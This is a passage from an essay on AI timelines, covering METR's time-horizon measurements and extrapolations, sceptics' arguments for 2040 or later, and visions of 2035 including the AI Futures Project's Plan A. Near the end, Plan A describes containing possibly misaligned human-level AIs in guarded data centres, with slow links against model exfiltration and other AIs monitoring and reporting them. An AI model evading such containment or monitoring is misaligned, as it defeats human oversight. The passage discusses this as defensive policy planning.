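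METR next fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the length of the task. It can be written as:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. For example, if h is 27 hours and b is 0.86, the agent has an 80% chance of completing a task of about five and a half hours and a 20% chance of completing one of 135 hours.

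The curve doesn't show how unevenly models perform on tasks of similar length. METR measured GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not how long the AI works on them. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. The human times come from people new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day. METR therefore warns that an agent with an eight-hour horizon may not be able to do the work an experienced employee does in eight hours.

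METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these estimates for models up to late 2025:

| Model | Year of release | 50% time horizon | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
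| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |

By May 2026 the models had become too capable for METR's existing tasks. METR warned that it could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and then added harder tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models reach up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on new tasks with checkable answers. They found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

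### From three days to a working year

A working month is about 167 hours and a working year about 2,000. To get from 27 hours to 167, the time horizon has to double 2.6 times, and to get to 2,000 it has to double 6.2 times. (The number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the target divided by 27.) Multiplying by the doubling time and counting from November 2026 gives these dates:

| 50% time horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
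|---|---|---|
| One working month | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| One working year | October 2028 | July 2030 |

METR found that time horizons doubled every seven months on average from 2019 to 2025, but growth has been faster in recent years. In January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for the period since 2023 and 89 days for the period since 2024. As a rough check, an increase from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 is nearly five doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. At that pace, horizons would reach a working year around January 2029.

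The table is based on the length of tasks that AI completes half the time. METR's estimate for Mythos Preview at 80% success was 3.1 hours, published on the same day in May as the warning about 16 hours. If the model's 50% horizon was near 16 hours, its 80% horizon was about a fifth as long. If that ratio still holds and horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, AI would complete tasks that take a person a working month at 80% success around May 2028, and tasks that take a working year around June 2029.

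In April 2026, when the AI Futures Project updated its forecasts, Kokotajlo thought AI would need an 80% horizon of one year to replace a company's human programmers (he had previously said three). A steady trend doesn't reach that horizon until mid-2029, but he expects AI to automate all AI research, including programming, in 2027. He therefore seems both to expect horizons to grow faster and faster and to trust other evidence more. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that forecasters disagree strongly about whether the trend should speed up. Since August, the group has preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

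### Where the extrapolation could break

Errors in the starting point have a fairly small effect on the projected dates. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January suite, and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in human times as large as the typical difference between people would make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. That is about 1.2 doublings, so it would move every date in the 3.6-month column by about four months.

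The doubling time matters much more, and it changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. The estimate could still be off if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check. The results also depend on which tasks METR uses. When METR changed its task suite in January, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made growth look faster. A researcher at METR (2026) warned in March that the results were becoming more sensitive to such choices as models ran out of tasks they couldn't do. The harder tasks should help, though most are probably too long for METR to time many people on.

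Some tenfold increases in task length are much harder for AI than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, which makes the progress between GPT-4 and early 2025 less impressive than it looked. This does not explain the growth since then, because the best models were already past 30 minutes by early 2025, and above that point difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of task length.

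Even a perfectly measured trend could slow down or speed up. Much of the recent progress in programming and mathematics has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Companies could increase this training quickly while it used a small share of their computing power, but once it uses most of that power, it can grow only as fast as the total. The trend could also steepen if AI is already speeding up AI research.

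It is also unclear how long a task AI must be able to complete before it can replace human programmers. The AI Futures Project lists this among the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons, and adds that perhaps no finite horizon would be enough. A year-long project in a company differs from a year-long test because its goals change and much of the knowledge it needs is in other people's heads.

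Some evidence from inside companies suggests that AI's horizons on real work are much shorter than METR-style estimates. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such estimates with data on research work at OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times longer than the horizons inside OpenAI and 41 times longer than those inside Google. If that gap stayed the same size, it would delay progress on real work by about five doublings, or about a year and a half. AI would then manage a month of real research work at 80% success around the end of 2029, and a year of it around the end of 2030. So even a 40-fold gap doesn't rule out human-level AI soon after 2030, as long as horizons on real work also double every 3.6 months. Naam's more damaging finding is that they don't seem to double that fast. OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June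 to October than the extrapolations predict.

### Tasks without checkable answers

Almost all of this evidence concerns tasks that a computer can check. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. A fourth measure showed no acceleration, though Epoch AI had too little early data to be sure. Reinforcement learning works best when success can be checked quickly. It is harder to apply to decisions such as which research direction to pursue, because the results may take months and may still be unclear.

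METR tested this kind of judgement in its November report by asking models to design new evaluations of AI, which its own staff then scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that the staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues did see improvement on tasks that are hard to score. But METR's staff design evaluations for a living, and if AI can't yet produce one that they would use, it can't yet do all of AI research.

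The newest models have not closed this gap. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found it substantially better than an earlier model, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on tasks from Epoch AI's own work.

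In the September 2026 discussion *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel asked three researchers for the most likely technical reason that the world might not be full of superintelligences in 2036. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, answered that a model's weaknesses, especially poor judgement and the inability to check its own work, limit what people can do with it. A model can write far more code than a person without making that person 100 times more productive. He also described a cycle in which each new model amazes people, who decide that it must be AGI, but starts to feel dumb after about a month. He finds it hard to say how many more times that will happen.

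Patel answers this kind of objection by arguing that researchers can find checkable stand-ins for general ability. They could measure how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. They could train one only on texts written before 1700 and see how long it takes to work out general relativity. Cindy Wu, one of the readers he was answering, thinks this skips most of the work of building AGI, which is turning a vague goal into a measure that an AI can't game.

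Wu's objection fits METR's results better, since designing a good evaluation is the task the models failed at. Patel may still be right about the longer run. The leading companies already have plenty of measures to improve on, and people can keep designing new ones while AI does the rest. Progress would then depend partly on how fast people work. It would probably still be faster than today, but this would fall short of the full automation that Kokotajlo expects in 2027.

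## The case for 2040 or later

People who expect human-level AI in 2040 or later reject different parts of the case for an earlier date. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) points out that each claim in that case, from automated AI research to superintelligence and a transformed world, is about both the direction of change and its speed.

Ege Erdil, the Google DeepMind researcher who debated Kokotajlo, mostly agrees with him about where AI is heading but doubts it will get there as quickly. He thinks most jobs depend on abilities that AI is slow to acquire. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, thinks language models are the wrong approach altogether. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

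### Why ordinary work may be the hardest to automate

Erdil explained his view in early 2025, when he and Matthew Barnett recorded a conversation for Epoch AI, where both then worked. They asked each other when economic growth would exceed 5% a year for a couple of years in a row. Erdil's median estimate was about 35 years away, while Barnett's was 10 to 15 years away, or roughly 2035 to 2040.

Barnett and Erdil agreed that AI's economic value would come mostly from work outside scientific research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared future AI to a "country of geniuses" in a data centre. Barnett thinks the comparison is misleading, because the economy spends very little on biologists and mathematicians and far more on people who make things, maintain them, organise other workers and extract resources. AI that could only do brilliant science would leave nearly all of that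 work to people. It might not even speed up science much. Erdil sees mathematics as one input to a process with probably hundreds of other bottlenecks.

The work that people still do is a bottleneck that limits how much AI can speed up a process. If AI does a share s of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, the process becomes 1/(1 − s) times as fast. Automating half the work doubles the speed, and automating 90% makes it ten times as fast. Improving the AI at the tasks it already does would not speed up the process further, because those tasks already take no time.

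Erdil thinks AI models lag behind in agency, common sense, and carrying out a long plan while adapting it to changing circumstances. These weaknesses were obvious in early 2025. Claude needed about 72 hours to get out of Mt Moon, a cave near the start of the video game *Pokémon Red*, even though it had seen many walkthroughs in training and could probably have told a stuck player what to do. Barnett found that Operator, an OpenAI agent that used a web browser, kept repeating the same steps because it couldn't work out which button led to the next page. Over the previous five years, models had gone from being worse than almost any human programmer at programming contests to being among the best in the world. Erdil saw no comparable improvement in agency, so he had no clear trend to extrapolate.

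METR's time horizons now provide a trend for planning and recovering from mistakes in software work, since a 27-hour task requires both. But METR's longest tasks have checkable answers, unlike much ordinary work.

Today's models are still weak at learning on the job. An employee usually remembers a correction from her first week, whereas models mostly depend on notes or fresh instructions. Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, agrees with the sceptics about this. He has argued for a year and a half that this weakness limits how productive models are, and he thinks it is "totally wrong" to conclude that GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work. He and Erdil differ mainly over how quickly AI research will fix the problem.

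### Moravec's paradox

In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make a computer match adults at intelligence tests or board games, and very hard to give one the perception and movement of a one-year-old. The usual explanation is that natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to make animals extremely good at seeing, grasping and moving, while people have been proving theorems for only a few thousand. Walking across a cluttered room feels easy only because the brain does the difficult part unconsciously.

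Erdil thinks the spread of ability among people roughly indicates which skills evolution has optimised. In chess, taking a computer from the level of a medium club player (a rating of about 1200) to that of a world champion (about 2800) took roughly a 100,000-fold increase in computing power and software efficiency combined. Human brains differ very little in size or energy use, so a gap that wide suggests that evolution never optimised them for chess. By contrast, no healthy adult needs 100,000 times as much food as another. Handling objects seems to be more like eating than like chess, since most people can assemble flat-pack furniture and the best are not vastly better at it than the rest.

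Barnett adds that people tend to judge AI by the wrong tasks. They are impressed by mathematics because few people can do it, and they overlook the skills everyone has. He argues that these ordinary skills are more valuable to the economy and harder to automate.

Erdil presents the pattern as a tendency with exceptions, and language is a large one. Nearly everyone learns to speak fluently, so language should have been one of the last abilities that machines acquired, but it came long before competent household robots. The most likely reason is that the internet contains trillions of words but no comparable record of how a hand feels for the thread of a screw. Companies can collect that kind of data by recording workers, running robots and building simulations. This is slow and expensive, but if data is the main obstacle, physical skills could arrive late but not decades late.

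Progress is also harder to judge in skills that nearly all adults have to about the same degree. A robot would be worse than everyone at such a skill for a long time and could then overtake almost everyone within a few years, so comparing today's robots with people reveals little about how close they are to human level. Progress in chess was easy for anyone to follow because programs took decades to pass weak players, then good ones, then champions.

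### How far Erdil's forecast has moved

Erdil's dates have come forward a lot since 2023:

| When he gave the forecast | What he was forecasting | Median |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | AI able to do any job that could be done remotely | 40 years away, or about 2063 |
| Early 2025 | The same | 30 years away, or about 2055 |
| November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |

The last target sounds harder than the first two, so the table may understate the change. He has also changed his mind about an intelligence explosion. In 2025, he and Tamay Besiroglu said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that they didn't think one was plausible, although they were convinced that AI would eventually make the economy grow explosively.

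Barnett asked Erdil in 2025 why he didn't "update all the way". If new evidence always moves a forecaster's date earlier, she should expect the next piece to do the same and move her date now. Erdil replied that he hadn't revised his forecast often enough to show a bias, and that he didn't believe Kokotajlo's dates. The reply was reasonable then but is weaker now that he has made another large revision in the same direction. Still, one period of surprisingly fast progress could explain all of his revisions, and that pace need not continue.

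Revenue influenced Erdil most. He considers it more objective than mathematics scores and more relevant to AI's economic value. In 2023 he said that the leading AI companies might be making $30 billion or $100 billion a year in ten years. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic reached a combined annual revenue rate of $100 billion in July 2026. Erdil was also too pessimistic about mathematics, expecting AI to take about twice as long as it did to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

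### The debate with Kokotajlo

Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed more than Patel expected when he brought them together in November 2026. Their main disagreement is about a "software-only singularity", the idea that AI could improve itself by using a fixed stock of chips and data more and more efficiently, with each advance helping to produce the next for a long time. This might produce ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give this more than a 10–20% chance in the next three years, while Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not.

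Neither man thinks the gap between those probabilities is huge. A 20% chance means odds of one to four, so Erdil would reach even odds after seeing evidence four times as likely in a world heading for an explosion as in one that isn't. Someone starting from 10% would need evidence nine times as likely. A single striking result about automated AI research in 2027 might be enough.

They also agree that even the lower probability is a reason for society to prepare a workable plan, and that antagonising China is a mistake if making superintelligence safe will take a global treaty. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development. The two also disagree about how well future AI systems, more numerous and more capable than humans, would treat humanity, and about how reassuring it is that today's systems mostly seem nice.

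Erdil's numbers imply quite a high chance of full automation by 2035. If an intelligence explosion would quickly lead to full automation, his forecasts amount to a 10–20% chance of full automation by the end of 2028 and a 50% chance by 2040. A straight line between those points gives slightly more than a third by the end of 2035. The figure would be lower if robots took years to catch up with software. But a third is above the 26–30% that AI researchers' 2023 answers imply for HLMI, and several times what they imply for the full automation of labour. Erdil counts as a sceptic mainly because the people he debates expect superintelligence so soon.

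His predictions for 2027 are bold too. He expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, and robots that do simple physical jobs such as folding laundry at roughly human speed. If he is right, AI will soon pass much harder versions of the *Pokémon* test that he found telling in 2025. But a great deal would still be left to automate. Folding laundry is one of thousands of physical tasks, and companies would have to build enormous numbers of cheap, reliable robots that can do them all.

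### Is something essential missing?

LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has a more basic objection than Erdil's. He thinks large language models are a dead end. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported this view in July 2026, and he repeated it in Seoul in October, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026). He now chairs AMI Labs, a company he founded to build what he calls world models.

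A language model learns to predict the next word. LeCun agrees that this works very well for programming and mathematics, where the sequences are fairly predictable, but says that most information about the physical world is much less predictable. For example, nobody can predict how every leaf in a video will move. A world model would instead learn physical laws and cause-and-effect relations. It could then predict what each possible action would do before choosing one.

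His best evidence is how quickly people learn. A teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice, but no company has built a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could. Nor has anyone built a robot that can do a new task without training for it. According to 新浪网's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), he said in late November that training on text alone can never produce human-level intelligence. In 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in some 50 times as much data through the eyes as the largest language models got from text.

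That comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because one moment of vision looks much like the next, and children born blind still learn to reason well. A bigger problem is that the leading companies no longer train on text alone. Their models also learn from images, sound and practice at tasks that a computer can score. LeCun could be right about text and still be wrong about those models. He also has a company to promote, as do the chief executives who predict AGI within a few years.

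Even if an ingredient is missing, we can't infer from that when human-level AI will arrive. Researchers could find the ingredient in two years or in thirty, and LeCun founded AMI Labs because he thinks he knows where to look. His concession about programming and mathematics is relevant because those skills make up much of AI research. Language models might help find the missing ingredient if AI can speed up AI research as much as Kokotajlo expects.

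LeCun combines his view of timing with a relaxed view of danger. He has "zero concerns" about human extinction and calls Amodei "deluded", as Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. Erdil shows that someone can have a late median forecast without reaching the same conclusion about danger.

### Sceptical claims that fell, and some that stand

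The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that larger neural networks would not be enough, and that AI also needed systems that manipulate explicit symbols, as algebra and computer programs do. Progress has not stalled since then. In March 2025 Todd named four sources of progress: initial training on more data, reinforcement learning, letting models think for longer, and building them into agents. All four have kept working so far. Marcus's argument about symbols has held up better. Today's models write and run code and use software that checks proofs, which is arguably a version of the combination he wanted.

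François Chollet created ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that people can solve from a few examples and that early language models mostly could not. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports that he argued in 2024 that the industry's focus on language models had delayed AGI by five to ten years. Nobody can test that claim, since it depends on what researchers would otherwise have done. But language models' performance on unfamiliar puzzles is no longer good evidence for it. According to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on the second version of the test. On the third version it scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, so it still needs some help from people.

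LeCun's point about the teenage driver, an example of data inefficiency, is still valid. Kokotajlo also takes data inefficiency seriously, but he and LeCun disagree about whether current methods can overcome it.

Such doubts were common in a March 2025 survey of 475 AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), in which 76% said that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI. Voss links their doubts to diminishing returns from hardware and a shortage of good training data. The result is now mostly of historical interest, because companies have since greatly expanded reinforcement learning and the use of agents as well as enlarging their models, so nobody has tested the approach the researchers were asked about. Researchers who doubted that scaling would be enough also didn't necessarily expect AGI to arrive late,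 since they could have expected a new idea the following year.

The most recent expert assessment of scaling is the November 2026 report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford University project that reports every five years. Its 12-person panel, chaired by Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford, concluded that building AI with ever more data and computing power had driven the main advances of the past five years but is now running into limits. New high-quality data is scarce, and computing power for the most advanced models costs too much, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Stanford AI100 report*. The panel expects the next phase to depend on better algorithms, smaller models and more time for models to reason.

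The panel did not predict a slowdown, although Constantin's headline was that scaling is "running out of road". *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the panel's twelve main conclusions, the last of which is that the next five years should surprise people as much as the past five if the current pace continues. Longer reasoning is also one of Todd's four sources of progress, so he and the panel disagree less than the headline suggests.

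The panel's comments on money better support a late date. It found that AI "is not yet paying its way", with no clear effect on economic statistics or companies' returns. If investors stopped paying for ever larger data centres, computing power would grow more slowly and progress would probably slow too, whether or not the technology lacks anything essential.

### At the speed of institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may be transformative. They use "normal" to mean that it is a tool like electricity or the internet, rather than something like a separate species. They offer this as a description of today's AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future, and advice about how to treat it.

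Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction depends on a distinction between inventing a technology and using it. In an example from a review on the legal website Jotwell, one company creates a better language model (invention), another turns it into a legal research tool (innovation), and law firms then adopt the tool in large numbers (diffusion). Narayanan and Kapoor think that most recent progress has been in invention. Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology* divide diffusion into early adoption and adaptation, in which people change how they work to suit the tool. Better models can greatly speed up the first steps but hardly speed up the last one.

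Their more recent work explains part of the delay. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper both men co-wrote, which proposes that developers measure an AI agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. Suppose two agents each get 90% of tasks right, but one always fails at the same kind of task and the other fails at random. A firm can use the first by giving that kind of task to a person. It has to check everything the second one does, which may take as long as doing the work.

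Interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay rose after GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they called this strange, arguing that if one release can change somebody's view of AI's future, the evidence behind that view can't have been very reliable. They are right, but by the same reasoning, an impressive new model would be only weak evidence against their thesis. The best tests of it are how quickly firms reorganise and how reliable AI agents become, and both take years to observe.

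Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years, as they say in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement with Kokotajlo and two of his colleagues. Slow adoption can't explain this forecast, because it concerns how good AI will be. The forecast fits the 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which the pooled date for the full automation of labour was 2116, though it sounds extreme next to Kokotajlo's.

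In the statement, both groups agree that test scores overstate how useful AI is in practice, that AI may still regularly fail at mundane tasks, and that what they call strong AGI may not arrive this decade. They disagree about how large the gap is between tests and real work. Kokotajlo and his colleagues think some tests of research and programming tasks are important evidence about when AI will automate AI research.

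Earlier technologies spread slowly, partly because people had to reorganize their work around them. A factory owner who bought an electric motor gained little until the factory was redesigned. AI that could do everything a remote employee does would require much less reorganization, since firms already know how to manage remote employees. Laws, professional licences and customers' distrust would still slow its adoption in medicine, law and government. They would delay its use much less inside AI companies, where staff can start using the technology the day they build it. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right about slow adoption in hospitals and courts in 2035 even if AI had taken over AI research years earlier.

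## What a good 2035 would look like

Most of LEAP's superforecasters (69.8%) and experts (57.5%) expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, but only 42.0% of the public did. Some of the other 58% may have expected little change, or equal good and bad effects, rather than harm.

The percentages also don't show what the optimists were hoping for. Someone who expects a cure for Alzheimer's and someone who expects a stock market boom would both count as optimists. A few writers have described success in much more detail, and they disagree about whether human-level AI should come soon or governments should slow it down.

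### A century of medicine in a decade

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei describes the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives. He uses "powerful AI" to mean a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone for days or weeks on anything a person could do through a computer. Its developer could run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He thought such AI could come as early as 2026, or much later. It isn't here yet. METR's results suggest that even the best public models can't be relied on for work that would take a person weeks. If powerful AI arrives in 2027, Amodei's five to ten years will end between 2032 and 2037.

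He predicts that biology and medicine would make 50 to 100 years of progress in that time. Doctors could prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, cut cancer deaths by 95% or more, prevent Alzheimer's and cure most mental illness. People might eventually live to 150.

Amodei argues that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are new tools for measuring or changing living things, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He thinks a shortage of talent limits these discoveries, because the same few researchers make them again and again, often years after they became possible. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He guesses that millions of brilliant AI researchers would make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

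Amodei doesn't predict a hundredfold speed-up, because some experiments have to wait for others. Suppose a treatment needs five rounds of animal tests, each lasting a year and depending on the one before. The treatment takes five years however capable the AI is, though AI could develop a thousand treatments side by side. Because experiments done in sequence set a minimum time, Amodei is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year, but he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten, which is at least as fast.

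He lists five things that limit what intelligence can do:

- The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells take days to grow, and human trials can take years.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few results from accelerators to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic, so even a huge increase in computing power lets no one predict them much further ahead.
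- People impose limits through laws, habits and governments.
- Physical laws are absolute.

Amodei expects AI to find ways around some of these limits, for example by developing cell tests to replace slower animal tests. He also thinks clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he thinks a year from start to finish is realistic for drugs that work that well. His prediction about ageing is harder to fit into a decade, and he concedes that people might have doubled the human lifespan by then without knowing it.

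Many biologists object that AI can analyse data but can't produce more data or improve its quality. Amodei replies that they are picturing a statistics tool, while he means a virtual biologist that designs experiments, directs robots or laboratory staff, and invents new ways to measure things. This answers the worry about quality well, but it is less convincing on quantity, because developing a thousand treatments at the same time would need far more laboratories, technicians and trial volunteers than exist now.

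Amodei wants the gains to reach poor countries quickly, and would consider it a terrible moral failure if they didn't. He thinks perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. His "dream scenario" for their economies is growth of 20% a year, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in five to ten years. At that rate, his starting figure of $2,000 per person would grow to about $12,400 in ten years, which is roughly China's level, but only to about $5,000 in five. He is less sure about jobs. At first, people would earn more by doing the parts of a job that AI can't. Eventually AI would be too good and too cheap for that, and he admits that nobody has a convincing plan for the economy after that point.

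Amodei argues that a coalition of democracies should secure the supply of chips, develop AI quickly and keep key equipment from its rivals. The coalition would then offer to share the benefits with countries that support it, until even its opponents found it better to join. He sees no reason to think that AI inherently favours democracy, since it also makes propaganda and surveillance easier.

### Capable tools, with people in charge

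Amodei's whole picture depends on AI that works on its own. Foresight Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* presents two alternatives for 2035. The institute, a non-profit that supports work on emerging technology, calls them plausible futures, not predictions or endorsements. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote both after interviewing technologists, economists and policy researchers.

In the first, called Tool AI, developers build powerful systems that assist people and have little ability to act on their own. Many are narrow, such as programs that predict the shapes of proteins. According to the Foresight Institute, tools like these could provide many of the benefits people expect from AGI. Autonomous human-level AI doesn't arrive by 2035, because people have chosen not to build it yet.

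If people did the tenth of a research project that requires judgement and AI tools did the rest instantly, the project would go ten times faster, which is the speed-up Amodei hopes to get from AI working alone. In practice people would probably keep more than a tenth, at least at first, and they would also need time to read what the tools produced. But a society that used AI only as a tool might give up less progress than one would think.

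In this future, people remain in charge of decisions and share the profits through what the scenario calls capital dividend funds. These national or regional funds own part of the data centres, robots and automated factories, and pay every citizen a dividend. Someone who lost her job to a machine would still have an income from her small share in the fund.

An obvious objection to Tool AI is that agents are more useful to their owners than tools. A firm that buys a tool still has to pay someone to use it, so a company or country that held back from using agents would lose business to one that didn't. This objection has grown stronger since the institute published the scenario, because AI companies now sell agents widely and use them for much of their own research. Switching to Tool AI in 2026 would therefore mean taking agents away from people who already have them.

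Nearly every expert Petrini and Erkers interviewed preferred Tool AI, at least for the near term. A reader of the launch post replied that when he surveyed users of the Effective Altruism Forum, only one of 39 votes was for banning AI agents, though he acknowledged that his question implied a permanent ban. The Foresight Institute replied that its experts mostly saw Tool AI as an interim stage in which society could get used to powerful tools and set up institutions to handle AGI, then build AGI later if it still wanted to. A temporary limit is easier to defend than a permanent one, but it faces the same commercial pressure while it lasts.

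### Defence in many hands

The institute's other future is called d/acc, short for "decentralised, democratic, defensive acceleration". Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, was one of the contributors. Supporters of d/acc want technology to advance quickly, but with many people controlling it and the technologies that protect people advancing fastest.

Much of the scenario is about ordinary infrastructure. Neighbourhoods have solar panels and batteries that earn money by trading electricity on normal days and keep the lights on when the grid fails. Local farms and seed co-operatives supplement large-scale agriculture, so a broken supply chain doesn't leave people hungry. Communities, co-operatives and local firms make most of the decisions. Human-level AI could come early or late, because d/acc is defined by who controls the technology and what they use it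 for. But d/acc doesn't fit well with a few companies racing to build AGI. The Future of Life Institute's podcast on the project treats both scenarios as alternatives to that race and also discusses combining them.

The most serious problem with d/acc is that making a technology widely available also gives it to attackers. If everyone can run an AI that is good at biology, someone can use it to design a pathogen. Supporters reply that this is why vaccines, secure software and early-warning systems have to be in place before the dangerous tools are common. That seems achievable for software, where one fix can protect millions of computers within days. It is harder for disease, because a new vaccine has to be physically given to each person.

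Cost is another problem. The scenario includes a warning about "resilience inequality", in which rich communities can afford several days of backup power and poor ones can't. Its proposed solution is that the most successful projects pay for themselves by selling services to the grid. One reader pointed out that batteries are still far too expensive for storing days' worth of electricity. This seems to be a real gap in the plan, because a battery that earns money by trading power within a single day only needs to hold a few hours' worth.

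### A pause at the level of top experts

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) is the most detailed of these accounts. The group published it in July 2026 as a recommendation, having concluded that without decisive action by the American and Chinese governments, superintelligence would arrive in 2030. Under the plan it arrives in 2040. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) gives the other main dates as 2029 for the agreement and 2035 for a pause. hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, sets out the opening moves, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan, explains the rest:

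1. The United States and China agree to regulate AI together. Each declares its data centres, and companies stop training new models while the two governments negotiate.
2. The governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make, and use sales records to trace the existing ones. They move almost all of them to licensed data centres that the other side's inspectors can visit.
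3. In the early 2030s companies resume training, under a limit on how capable their models may be. Both countries raise the limit at the same time. Companies publish their research methods, and people everywhere can use the models.
4. In about 2035 the governments stop raising the limit, when AI has reached the level of the best human experts. Huge numbers of these AIs then work on alignment, along with medicine and most other problems.
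5. Around 2040, if researchers are very certain that the AIs are aligned, governments give them the final say over such things as nuclear weapons. People still make policy, but an AI could refuse a rogue leader's order to launch. Work on superintelligence follows.

By most definitions, then, human-level AI exists by 2035 under Plan A. The plan mainly delays the step after it. It stops at that level because its authors think people could contain such AIs even if some were misaligned. The AIs would run in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. Other companies' AIs would watch them and report anything suspicious to people. Nobody expects these measures to contain a superintelligence.

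Few people would find life under the proposal slow, although Axios' *First look* (2026) summed it up as "slow everything down". Governments let the economy double every year but no faster, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036 or 2037, as Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox. Governments cap growth because growth at this pace could upset the balance of power. If America grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, the ratio of the American economy to China's would multiply by 1.25 each year, and by about nine over a decade.

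Everyone else gains through a citizen's dividend, which starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035. These figures are hard to interpret because the plan ties the dividend to computing power and adjusts it for a collapse in the price of most goods. Mowshowitz finds the economic projections too optimistic but not crazy, and argues in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) that the plan would still work if growth were much slower.

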